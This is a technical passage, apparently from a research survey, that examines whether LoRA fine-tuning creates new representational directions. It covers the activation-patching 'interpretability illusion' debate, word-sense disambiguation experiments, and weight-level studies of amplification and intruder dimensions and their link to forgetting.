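If the tuned model then loses its gains, it needed something along v. Setting the value along v to zero may push the activation outside its normal range, so the average over both senses is often a better replacement. Sampling noise also affects this test. In the example with 200 sentences per class, the estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.62 with the true one, so removing it leaves 3.9 of the original gap of 5. That remaining gap alone could let the model keep working, and a new probe would find what looks like a second direction.

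She can also swap values along v, which is activation patching restricted to one direction. If A and B are sentences with different senses, she replaces B's activation with

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

and checks whether the model now treats "bank" in B as it would in A.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can succeed along a direction the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the middle value plus the last. The output is therefore always x and comes entirely from the last value. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The middle value is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed, so they call it dormant.

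If we run the network on 1 and swap in values from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first and middle hidden values, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in a normal run on 5, even though the third value, which carries the signal in normal runs, stays at 1. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first value and changes the output through the dormant middle value.

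Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Each sentence introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and then had John give something to the other person, so the right completion was "Mary". The model uses the order in which the names first appear. To find a direction for that order, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent until swapping along it changes the answer. They searched both in an MLP that earlier circuit research had found unimportant for the task and in the residual stream after it. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

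| What the swap replaced | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

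The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that the output matrix maps to zero, and replacing the whole MLP activation did not help. The part mapped to zero also separated the two name orders better than the rest of the direction did, but swapping along it alone had no effect. A probe on that part would have found information that cannot influence the output. After Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the search found a more effective direction. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks.

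### The published reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary along directions that have no effect on the output of later weights, so a faithful direction will usually have a component with no effect too.

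To show this, they apply the test to the value that actually carries the signal in the toy network. After they drop the part that doesn't affect the output, the swap from 1 to 5 yields only 1.8, so the true direction appears to fail the test. But the result is this low because the remaining vector has length 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues define swaps for vectors of length 1. With length 1, the swap yields 5 and the true direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the toy network's single output depends on only one direction. The test can't distinguish the two directions there, but it can in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 directions.

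Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that a swap can halve a tiny preference without changing what the model does. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component rarely flips an answer alone, but that three together would. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. That objection does not apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used different names and templates.

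The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found a direction that flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream but only 4% in the MLP. They also warn that activations that correlate strongly with a concept may have little or no causal effect.

Dormant directions matter most for fine-tuning. An adapter could extend the model by writing along a direction that later layers can read but that the base model leaves unused, doing in every run what the swap did artificially. Finding a direction that works in the *base* model through a trained search therefore doesn't prove that the base model was using it, because the tuned model may have been the first to do so.

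### Controls for a claim of a new direction

A small cosine between a base direction and a tuned direction is compatible with extension, rotation, amplification and noise. To support a claim that an adapter has added a direction, a study would need at least the following:

1. The researcher uses the same estimator, layer, token and regularisation in both models, and reports the angle with and without whitening.
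2. She measures split-half reliability in each model, compares the models on separate sentences, and finds a corrected cosine well below 1.
3. She obtains chance levels from shuffled labels, and uses the debiased version if she reports CKA.
4. She shows on new sentences that the base model barely separates the classes along the tuned direction, with a threshold for "barely" that she chose beforehand.
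5. She checks the base model's other layers and tokens for the same direction, since an adapter may have moved it from there.
6. She trains another adapter on an unrelated task and shows that it doesn't turn the direction by a similar amount.
7. She removes the direction from the tuned model and finds that the gains disappear, while removing a random direction with similar variance does little.
8. She swaps values along the direction in the residual stream and finds that answers flip on new sentences, and that the effect survives when she drops the part that later layers ignore.

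## A controlled experiment on word senses

Researchers can apply many of these controls to word sense disambiguation. *Towards General-Domain Word Sense Disambiguation* (Ming, Zhong and Li, 2025) defines this task as choosing a word's correct meaning in context from a predefined inventory. For "She moored the boat at the bank", a dictionary might offer the definitions, or glosses, "sloping land beside a river" and "a financial institution", and the system should choose the first. *GlossAdapter* (Manikandan, Wen and Dewan, 2026) already uses LoRA for this task, combining it with a part-of-speech filter to avoid training an entire model.

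### Why word senses suit the question

The dictionary fixes the classes before the researcher looks at the activations, so she can't choose classes to fit the directions she finds. She also knows which word to examine. "Bank" is the same token in "She moored the boat at the bank" and "She cashed the cheque at the bank", so its vector is identical before the first layer. Any later difference at that token must come from layers that bring in context. She can record where the senses separate in the base model and in the tuned one.

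The two sentences also suit activation patching, because patching an activation from the boat sentence into the cheque sentence could make the model choose the river gloss. She would expect patching "boat" to change the answer in early layers and patching "bank" to change it in later layers, because attention has moved the information to "bank" by then.

Most large language models are decoders, which complicates this because each token can draw only on earlier tokens. In "The bank was steep and muddy", the words that settle the meaning of "bank" come after it, so the activation at that token can't separate the senses. If the prompt then asks what "bank" means, the second "bank" can draw on the whole sentence. But an adapter might learn to copy the sense from "steep" to that second "bank". The direction would look new there, although the base model already had the information at "steep". By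 the definitions used here, that is reconnecting, a form of reuse.

The answer format can also confound the experiment. If the prompt lists the glosses as options A and B, a direction at the last token may separate the two letters rather than the two senses. Reversing the order of the options would test for this, because the same sentence's projection onto the direction would change sign only if the direction separates the letters.

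### "Subspace extension" in the middle layers

In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang and colleagues used this task to test whether LoRA creates new discriminative directions ("emergence") or reshapes existing ones. They evaluated behaviour, used causal localisation to identify which parts of a model affect its answers, and analysed the geometry of the representation space.

They conclude that LoRA learns new discriminative directions in the middle layers, concentrated at the token positions critical for the task. They call this "subspace extension" because the adapter enlarges the set of directions that separate the classes. They think this explains why the tuned models excel in the training domain but transfer poorly.

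The abstract gives no models, datasets, scores, layer numbers or angles, and it omits how the directions were estimated and which activations were replaced. These details determine how much the result shows. For example, with a few hundred sentences per sense, an angle of 80 degrees could come from sampling noise unless a split-half baseline rules that out.

Causal localisation can support the claim that the change is in the middle layers, but the claim that the directions are new depends on the geometry. Suppose a researcher replaces the tuned model's activation at "bank" in a middle layer with the base model's activation, and the gain from fine-tuning disappears. The adapter's effect must then pass through that layer and token. But the gain would also disappear if the adapter had only amplified an existing direction there.

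### What the modified adapter can show

As a proof of concept, Wang and colleagues used their findings to redesign the adapter. They concentrated its capacity in the layers they had identified, promoted "rank diversity" and lightly calibrated the answer tokens. They report consistent improvements in the training domain and across domains, without a larger training budget.

An engineer can concentrate capacity in fewer layers without training more parameters. Rank 32 in eight layers uses as many trainable parameters as rank 8 in 32 layers of the same shape. Rank diversity could mean giving different layers different ranks, or preventing the r pairs of directions in one update from duplicating each other. Calibration usually means correcting a model's general preference for some answers over others.

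The redesign makes three changes at once, so an overall gain does not show which one helped. Calibration could improve transfer without changing any internal direction. Suppose a tuned model scores each sentence along one direction and chooses the river sense when the score is above zero. In the training domain, river sentences average 1 and money sentences average −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the model gets 84% right. In another domain, every score is 1 higher, so river sentences average 2, money sentences average 0, and accuracy falls to 74%. Subtracting 1 from every score restores accuracy to 84% without changing the direction.

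Concentrating capacity in the middle layers could help under either hypothesis. If these layers already contain the clearest information about word senses, they are the best place to amplify or reconnect it. Leaving the other layers alone might also improve transfer by avoiding damage to them.

The cross-domain gain is also hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation of poor transfer. If new directions make transfer worse, then adding capacity where the adapter learns them and encouraging more variety among them should make it worse still, but Wang and colleagues report that transfer improved. They could reply that a focused adapter learns better directions, which follow the word's meaning rather than features specific to one domain. That may be true, but transfer would then depend on what a direction represents, not on whether it is new.

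To separate the effects of the three changes, a researcher could train all eight combinations with equal budgets and several random starts, plus a control with the same capacity in randomly chosen layers. If adapting the identified layers without calibration or rank diversity clearly worked better than adapting the random ones, that would confirm that location matters, but it would leave open whether the directions in those layers are new.

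### Word senses in frozen models

The claim of novelty must also be consistent with evidence that pretrained models separate word senses without fine-tuning. In *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) tested several encoders, models such as BERT in which each token can draw on the words on both sides of it. They took word senses from WordNet and the Oxford Dictionary of English and averaged the activation vectors for each sense to get a centroid. They then assessed each layer by measuring similarity to these centroids.

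With two senses, choosing the more similar centroid amounts to reading a single direction. If the centroids μ₁ and μ₂ are scaled to length 1, the first one wins when

h·μ₁ > h·μ₂, or equivalently h·(μ₁ − μ₂) > 0

So if this method distinguishes two senses accurately, the frozen model already has a direction that separates them. DeBERTa-v3 did best of the models tested. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers (7 and 8), about 15 percentage points above the output layer's.

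Wang and colleagues found their new directions in the middle layers too. An adapter there may well have usable sense directions in its input already. If a decoder also loses some of this signal towards its output, an adapter could improve the answers by strengthening the signal or moving it to a direction that later layers preserve. The comparison is only suggestive because encoders and decoders build up context differently.

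Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, provide evidence from decoders. Their method, ACROS, leaves every weight of the pretrained model frozen and adds a separate path beside it. A small network turns each token's initial vector into several "sense vectors", which capture different aspects of the word. For "article", one is close to "published" and another to "newspaper". A second component uses the frozen model's hidden states, its internal activation vectors, to decide how much of each sense vector to include at each position. The result is

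new hidden state = frozen hidden state + g × mixture of sense vectors

The number g starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original, as with LoRA. Cruz and Aji trained the new path on 10.5 billion tokens of web text, without labelled word senses. In the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model, perplexity on a standard benchmark stayed at about 25.1.

They then tested whether the new path could identify word senses. For each of 7,253 word occurrences, they compared the sense activations in the sentence with those for prompts such as "bank: a financial institution" and chose the closest gloss. They repeated the test with the frozen model's hidden states in place of the sense activations. They also tried choosing the gloss to which the base model assigned the highest probability. The scores below are F1, which equals the percentage of correct answers when a method answers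 every item.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Supervised system (BEM) | 79.0 |
| Always choose WordNet's first sense | 65.2 |
| ACROS sense activations | 64.95 |
| Frozen model's hidden states | 63.75 |
| Base model's gloss probabilities | 56.24 |

The new path improved on the frozen hidden states by only 1.2 points. Cruz and Aji conclude that ACROS adds a cleaner way to access the semantic information, not the information itself. The design of ACROS supports this conclusion, because the new path gets all its information about the context from the frozen hidden states.

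The bottom two rows use the same frozen model and the same glosses, but reading the hidden states scores 7.5 points higher than using the model's output probabilities. A base model can therefore answer poorly while its activations contain a better answer. If a LoRA adapter then raises the score, the gain does not show that the base model lacked the necessary information.

However, these scores are weaker evidence than they look that the frozen model separates word senses by context. WordNet generally lists the most common sense first, and always choosing the first sense scores 65.2 without reading the sentence. The hidden-state method could partly be matching each word to the gloss of its most common sense. Scores for less common senses alone would be more informative. The gap between the frozen model and the supervised system also leaves open the possibility that an adapter computes something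 the base model did not, although the supervised system had labelled examples and the frozen model had none.

Cruz and Aji also tested whether changing these representations affects the model's predictions. They took 5,161 words in context for which people had suggested substitutes, such as "story" for "article", and tried to make those substitutes more likely. Changing the best single coordinate of the frozen hidden state raised their probability about six times as much as boosting the best sense vector, but it disturbed the model's overall predictions about 31 times as much. The frozen output layer can therefore already respond to directions related to word meaning. Since the search for the best coordinate used the human answers, this result doesn't show that the model normally uses that coordinate. Cruz and Aji chose the best sense vector in the same way, but an automatic choice without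 those answers still succeeded in about 90% of cases.

### How a new direction can carry old information

A new direction can carry old information because A determines what the update reads, while B determines where it writes.

The formula for the first training step makes this precise. Subedi and colleagues assume that each class has its own average activation and average gradient, and that variation around the two averages is unrelated within a class. As before, suppose that the two senses are equally common and that the loss falls when their outputs move along g and −g. If δ is the difference between their average activations at the layer's input, the first step, with learning rate η and s = α/r, gives

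B₁ = ½ηs g(Aδ)ᵀ

The update then separates the average outputs for the two senses by

sB₁Aδ = ½ηs²‖Aδ‖² g

This new gap points along g, which may be perpendicular to the old sense direction. But its size depends on δ, the separation the frozen model already had at the layer's input. If δ is zero, the first step creates no gap between the averages. A researcher who compared only the output directions could correctly report a new direction, even though all the information in it came from the base model.

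*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves that, in a simplified attention layer, a rank-1 update to the matrices that write into the residual stream can shift the stream only along a single line. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that a trained adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For nearly all pairs of these vectors, the cosine similarity was close to 1 or −1. The adapter therefore wrote along roughly the same line on both texts, with mainly the amount and sign varying.

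An adapter for "bank" could work in the same way, adding a vector v for the river sense and −v for the money sense. B would set the direction of v, and A's product with the existing activations would set the sign.

Fine-tuning can also produce a much stronger form of extension than moving an existing signal. Suppose each of two features in the base model is equally often 1 or −1. The word has its first sense when the features match, as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and its second when they differ, as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both senses average (0, 0), so δ is zero, and a linear classifier can get at most 75% right, by separating one of the four pairs from the rest. But two MLP neurons could detect every match if one responds only to (1, 1) and the other only to (−1, −1). If fine-tuning produces such neurons, the tuned model has a new direction that carries the result of a new computation.

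### The measurement that would settle it

The most direct test is to give the trained adapter the base model's activations. The researcher runs the base model on new sentences and records the input h to one adapted layer. She then applies only that layer's update, computing Wh + sBAh, and continues the forward pass to the point where she measured the tuned direction v. She compares the resulting gap between the senses along v with the gaps in the base model and the fully tuned model.

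| Gap along v in the base model | Gap after adding one layer's update | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Larger | The adapter amplified an existing direction |
| Almost none | Close to the tuned model's | The direction is new, but the layer's input already contained the information |
| Almost none | Still small | The gap depends on changes in other adapted layers |

In the last case, she would train linear classifiers on the base model's other layers and tokens. If one separates the senses in new sentences, the adapters may have moved existing information. If none does, that suggests the adapters added a new computation, although the classifiers could also fail because the training sample was too small.

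She can check the second case by removing the base model's sense direction from the adapter's input alone. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, she replaces sBAh with

sBA(h − (u·h)u)

while leaving Wh unchanged. If the gap along v disappears, the adapter was reading the old direction and writing its signal to the new one. If the gap remains, the adapter may be using other directions that carry the same information, so she should remove those as well, until a newly trained classifier does no better than chance on the adapter's input.

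The frozen-model studies make the second row the most plausible explanation for Wang and colleagues' result, but this test would have to confirm it. If it does, the direction would be new, as they claim, but the model would already have had the information about word senses before adaptation.

A similar comparison could test their explanation of poor transfer. A researcher would train a linear classifier on the frozen activations, using the same labelled sentences that trained the adapter, and test both in another domain. The classifier adds no directions to the model, so if its accuracy falls as much as the adapter's, new directions are not needed to explain the drop. If the classifier transfers well and the adapter does not, the subspace-extension account becomes more credible, although other side effects of changing the weights could still be responsible.

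## Evidence from the weights

A researcher can look for new directions in a trained adapter by comparing the tuned weights with the base weights, without running the model on any text. In the two best-known comparisons, Hu and colleagues reported amplification, and Shuttleworth and colleagues reported intruder dimensions. These findings could both be true of the same adapter, although they seem to conflict, because the two groups measured different things.

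### Amplification in GPT-3

Hu and colleagues examined the query matrix in layer 48 of GPT-3's 96 layers. They took the update's singular vectors, with the output directions as the columns of U and the input directions as the columns of V, and computed

‖UᵀWV‖

where ‖ ‖ is again the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This number measures how strongly the base matrix W already connects the update's input directions to its output directions. Dividing the size of the update by it gives what they call the amplification factor. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with W's own strongest directions and with random ones.

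| Query matrix, layer 48 | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| W along the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| W along its own strongest directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| W along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Amplification factor | 21.5 | 1.9 |

At rank 4, the pretrained weight matrix W is about 16 times as strong along the update's directions as along random ones, but only 1.5% as strong as along its own top four directions. From this, *LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* concludes that the update amplifies directions that W contains but does not emphasise. The paper attributes the smaller amplification factor at rank 64 to the many extra directions that the task didn't need.

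The evidence for reuse is that W is stronger along the update's directions (0.32) than along random ones (0.02). The factor of 21.5 is not itself evidence of amplification, because the factor grows as W gets weaker along the update's directions. A random update of the same size would have a factor of about 340, and an update along directions where W has no strength would have an infinite one.

The measure also can't distinguish amplifying from reconnecting. In the map example, the base matrix W sends east to east and north to north. An update that sends east to north uses existing input and output directions, but W sends nothing from east to north, so the update's amplification factor would also be infinite.

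Hu and colleagues also measured the overlap between the update's top four directions and the strongest 10% of W's singular vectors. On a scale from 0 to 1, it barely exceeded 0.2. Random directions would score about 0.1, so the update is only slightly concentrated in W's strong directions, and most of it lies among the other 90%.

Hu and colleagues also compared the input directions in A between an adapter trained at rank 8 and one trained at rank 64. Only the top direction overlapped substantially, with a similarity above 0.5. Two rank-64 adapters with different random starts also shared some of their top directions, while two random matrices shared none. This suggests that the data and the base model determine the shared directions. Hu and colleagues suspect that the remaining directions are mostly noise accumulated during training. The overlap doesn't show whether the shared directions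 are new or already existed in the base model, since two adapters could learn the same direction in either case.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the tuned matrix, rather than the update alone, with the base matrix. They count intruder dimensions as follows:

1. Compute the singular vectors of the base matrix and of the tuned matrix.
2. Take the k strongest output singular vectors of the tuned matrix, usually the top 10.
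3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each one with *every* output singular vector of the base matrix.
4. Count a tuned vector as an intruder if its best match, ignoring sign, falls below a threshold ε.
5. Add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

They applied this test to RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, after tuning it on six classification tasks, including sentiment, fact checking and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They also tested 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that other researchers had tuned on instructions, mathematics or code. They repeated the tests with different values of ε.

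The RoBERTa models consistently had intruders at ranks up to 16, and LLaMA2-7B had them at ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 adapter for mathematics had none, and its spectrum looked much like that of a fully fine-tuned model. Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder among the top 10 singular vectors, even at lenient values of ε (0.6 to 0.9). But when Shuttleworth and colleagues counted further down the spectrum in the models tuned on code, they found similar numbers of intruders with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

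Intruders grow gradually during training, and their directions keep changing as they grow. Their number depends on more than rank. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, while the random seed made little difference. When the scaling constant α was set to twice the rank, high-rank RoBERTa adapters had few or no intruders, but when α was fixed at 8, even adapters with very high ranks had them. Freezing A and training only B sharply reduced the number. Shuttleworth and colleagues think this is because multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates differences in strength. For example, if A and B are each three times as strong in one direction as in another, their product can be nine times as strong.

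Intruders are compatible with Hu and colleagues' findings. At rank 4, the root-mean-square singular value of their update was about 3.5, compared with about 0.6 for W (assuming GPT-3's width of 12,288). If the update's directions mix many of W's singular vectors, the tuned matrix could easily have strong singular vectors that match none of the old ones. Hu and colleagues would call this amplification because W had some strength along those directions, while Shuttleworth and colleagues might call it an intruder because W had no single matching vector.

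### Intruders and forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text similar to the base model's training data. They tuned RoBERTa on entailment at rank 8 with several learning rates and compared the checkpoints from each pass through the data. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B. The number of intruders had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy on the tuned task in either model.

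The correlations between intruder dimensions and forgetting are weaker evidence of causation than they look, because many of the checkpoints come from the same training runs, and longer training and higher learning rates increase both. Full fine-tuning usually caused more forgetting than LoRA despite producing almost no intruder dimensions, so forgetting doesn't require them. Whether they cause some of the forgetting in LoRA is still an open question.

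To test this, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix that had one and left the rest of the tuned weights unchanged. The table shows some of their results. Accuracy is relative to the unmodified tuned model, and the last column is the share of forgetting that disappeared.

| Model and task | Rank | Intruder strength kept | Change in accuracy | Forgetting removed |
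|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 30% | −0.1% | 33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 30% | −15.0% | 46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 70% | −2.7% | 28.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | 30% | −5.0% | 12.7% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 70% | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 50% | −2.7% | 13.7% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 10% | −18.7% | 13.3% |

The first row is among the most favourable cases. The same treatment reduced the rank-16 mathematics model's accuracy by 15%, and cutting the rank-1 entailment model's intruders to a tenth of their strength reduced its accuracy even more. The tasks therefore depended on these directions, at least at low rank, but not on their full strength, since weakening them by 30% usually had almost no effect on accuracy.

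Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting and left accuracy roughly flat. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened a neighbouring singular vector that came from pretraining and had a similar singular value. Forgetting then rose and accuracy fell faster, so weakening just any strong direction doesn't give the same benefit.

This is good evidence that intruders cause some forgetting, though not most of it. Their abstract describes LoRA's forgetting as "vastly localized" to the intruder dimension, but across the models and strengths in their tables, the largest reduction for any one model ranged from about 12% to 52%. (A matrix can have several intruders, and they changed only the top one, so the full contribution may be larger.)

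The control also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that shrinking *any* large part of the update might reduce forgetting, whether or not that part forms an intruder. Weakening an intruder moves the model back towards the base model, whereas weakening a pretrained direction moves it further away. A better control would shrink the update by the same amount along directions that resemble pretrained singular vectors.

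### Six tasks in sequence

If each adapter adds its own intruders, they should accumulate as several adapters are trained in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues tuned RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence: entailment, duplicate questions, sentiment, social reasoning, pronoun resolution and fact checking. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started the next task with a fresh one. They then tested the model on all six tasks, retraining only the small classification layer for each test.

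LoRA and full fine-tuning began with equal accuracy on the first task. As training continued on later tasks, LoRA at every rank lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost the most. LoRA's weight matrices gained new intruder dimensions with each task, while full fine-tuning kept the base matrices' singular vectors largely intact. This is the opposite of the usual result for a single task, where LoRA forgets less.

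Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute the reversal to the accumulated intruders, but they did not weaken the intruders in this experiment to see whether the old abilities came back. Low rank might produce intruders but harm sequential training in some other way. However, their account fits another result, in which high-rank adapters with α fixed at 8 had more intruders and also lost more performance on the earlier tasks.

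### The strength at which an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar calculate how strong an update has to be before it creates an intruder. They start with a rank-1 update θuvᵀ, which reads the input direction v, writes along the output direction u, and has strength θ. A small θ only tilts the old singular vectors slightly. Above a critical value of θ, a new singular value separates from the old ones, and its singular vector aligns more closely with u as θ grows.

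The derivation is simplest for a square matrix W with singular values σᵢ. An exact equation gives the singular values of the tuned matrix from the σᵢ and the overlaps of u and v with W's singular vectors. Xie and Alanwar then assume that u and v point in random directions, so that the overlaps are all about equal in size and have random signs. The terms that depend on the signs cancel, and a new singular value z above the old ones has to satisfy

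φ(z) = 1/θ, where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all i

As z moves up from the largest old singular value, φ(z) only falls. If θ is too small, 1/θ is larger than any value φ reaches in that range, and the equation has no solution. The critical strength is therefore

θ* = 1/φ(z₀)

where z₀ lies just above the largest singular value of W. Rectangular matrices need an extra term for the surplus dimensions, but the argument is the same.

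For example, if a large square matrix of random numbers is scaled so that its largest singular value is 2, the formula gives a critical strength of 1, half the largest singular value. An update of strength 2 creates a new singular value of 2.5, and the cosine between its output singular vector and u is 0.87.

In the same example, an update of total size 2 crosses the threshold easily if it is concentrated in a single direction. If it is spread evenly over 16 directions, each has a strength of 2/√16 = 0.5, and none crosses. The spread-out update is just as large in total, but it slightly alters many existing singular vectors instead of creating a new one.

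For a trained adapter, the critical multiplier is θ* divided by the largest singular value of the update. If it is 2, the update would have to double in size before an intruder appeared. If it is below 1, the adapter should already have an intruder.

This explains part of the difference from full fine-tuning. In Xie and Alanwar's fully fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the strongest component of the change was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to create an intruder. The change was spread over hundreds of directions, but spreading a fixed change evenly over 385 directions weakens each by a factor of only about 20. The total change must therefore also have been small, or have lain mostly along the base matrix's strongest directions, which their measure leaves out. A small change would be unsurprising, because engineers usually use a much lower learning rate for full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa,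 Shuttleworth and colleagues used 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00015 for LoRA at rank 8.

### Testing the threshold on trained adapters

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 9,840 matrices across 18 adapters for seven base models, including a mixture-of-experts model and Mamba, which has no attention layers. They scaled each update to 25 strengths across a hundredfold range and recorded the first strength at which an intruder appeared among the top 10 singular vectors, with ε set at 0.5. They then compared these measured thresholds with the predicted ones.

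The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices, above the 70% pass mark set before the scans. On six adapters trained by other people, the average was 81%. At the adapters' normal strength, the predictions distinguished fairly well between matrices with and without intruders. When one matrix of each kind was taken from the same adapter, the one with the intruder had the higher predicted vulnerability 89% of the time on average.

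The 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because thresholds within an adapter are similar. Assigning every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold would have scored 83%, although that requires running the scans first and can't identify which matrices are vulnerable. A cruder rule, which uses the largest singular value of W as the critical strength, scored 71% but ranked the matrices slightly better (a correlation of 0.72 versus 0.66).

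The formula also requires a choice of z₀. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above the largest singular value changes the predicted threshold by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in a typical matrix of the main language models, which exceeds the margin for a successful prediction. Xie and Alanwar fixed their choices in advance, so they did not tune them to the result. They later found that averaging two choices of z₀ brought 98% of predictions within a factor of two. They selected that average using their own adapters, but 99.7% of predictions for the six external adapters also fell within that range.

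Trained adapters typically created intruders 1.2 to 1.5 times earlier than the formula predicts. About half of this gap disappeared when Xie and Alanwar used the actual overlap of the update with W's singular vectors instead of assuming a random direction. Most of the rest arose because an adapter with many directions has many chances to cross the threshold.

Whether LoRA creates intruders at all turned out to depend heavily on the base model. With similar training on mathematics at rank 256, 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, but none did in OLMo-2. In the Qwen and Llama adapters of the same rank, 8% to 17% had them. The learning rate had an equally large effect on Mistral:

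| Learning rate (Mistral-7B, rank 256) | Matrices with intruders |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

LoRA may or may not add new singular vectors, even with the same method, model and data, so a general claim either way is misleading.

The effect of rank also depends on the learning rate. On Mistral, Xie and Alanwar found that the share of matrices with intruders rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruders at high ranks. For RoBERTa, they set α to twice the rank and held the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the learning rate fell as the rank rose. Xie and Alanwar used the same learning rate at every rank, which might explain the conflict with the RoBERTa results. On LLaMA2-7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues saw intruders disappear most clearly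 at rank 2,048, far above any rank Xie and Alanwar tried.

### Strength, location and direction

Xie and Alanwar also tested whether crossing the threshold causes forgetting. They strengthened either the matrices they predicted would have intruders or the remaining matrices, adding the same total amount to the weights each time. On Mistral, strengthening the first group raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.9 to 9,340, while strengthening the second raised it to only 39.

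But the groups were very unequal on Mistral. Of its 224 matrices of the kind they adapted, they predicted intruders in 221, so the other group contained only three. Damaging 221 matrices could easily be worse than damaging three, whatever happens to their singular vectors. The split on Qwen was more balanced, at 143 to 53, and perplexity rose by 4.20 for the first group and 2.69 for the second. The ratio between the two rises was also about 1.5 on Llama. These results support a real but modest effect, though the difference could still reflect which matrices the first group contained, because matrices with low thresholds may be more fragile in other ways.

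Xie and Alanwar's artificial updates separate direction from strength more cleanly. All five kinds had the same total size:

| Artificial update | Result |
|---|---|
| One random direction | Intruder in every matrix, at the predicted strength |
| 16 random directions | Intruders only at about three times that strength |
| One of W's weaker singular vectors | New outlying singular value, but no intruder |
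| W's strongest singular vector | No intruder at any strength |
| Several of W's strongest singular vectors | No intruders at any strength |

The third row shows that a large new singular value does not always mean a new direction, so a researcher has to check the vector as well. This experiment measured only the weights. Comparing forgetting after the first and third updates would test whether a new direction causes more forgetting than an equally strong old one.

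Attempts to reduce forgetting suggest that the update's overall strength matters a great deal. On Mistral at rank 256, ordinary LoRA raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 4.71. Limiting α separately for each matrix, so that its update stayed below the threshold, cut the rise to 1.77. Using one smaller α for all the matrices worked about equally well, and halving the learning rate cut the rise to 1.12. All of these models solved at least as many school mathematics problems as the original. An engineer could therefore avoid much of the forgetting with a weaker update, without identifying which directions were new.

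Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that they trained all their main adapters with α at twice the rank, tested five of the seven base models only on mathematics, and ran most configurations only once. A second batch of experiments added more models, tasks and learning rates, and gave similar results. The definition of an intruder still depends on the chosen cut-offs, although the results met both pass criteria for any ε from 0.25 to 0.70.

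Xie and Alanwar contrast their threshold with a 2026 theory of forgetting by Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard. As Xie and Alanwar describe it, the theory covers how token vectors move through the layers of a simplified attention model, in which each token responds to the average of the others. It predicts abrupt changes as the adapter grows or the model gets deeper, but it assumes the adapter has no preferred direction and makes no prediction about the singular values of a particular weight matrix. Koubbi and colleagues also observed that trained adapters tend to align with the dominant pretrained direction in value matrices, which determine what an attention head copies. The results for artificial updates suggest that strongly aligned adapters would create no intruders there. Xie and Alanwar consider this alignment compatible with their threshold, because the alignment concerns the update's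 direction and the threshold concerns the strength at which an intruder appears.

### How many directions carry the task

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Surgery* that a small subset of a trained adapter's singular directions produces most of its effect on the task, and that many of the others are neutral or harmful. An adapter with 16 directions per matrix may therefore need only a few of them.

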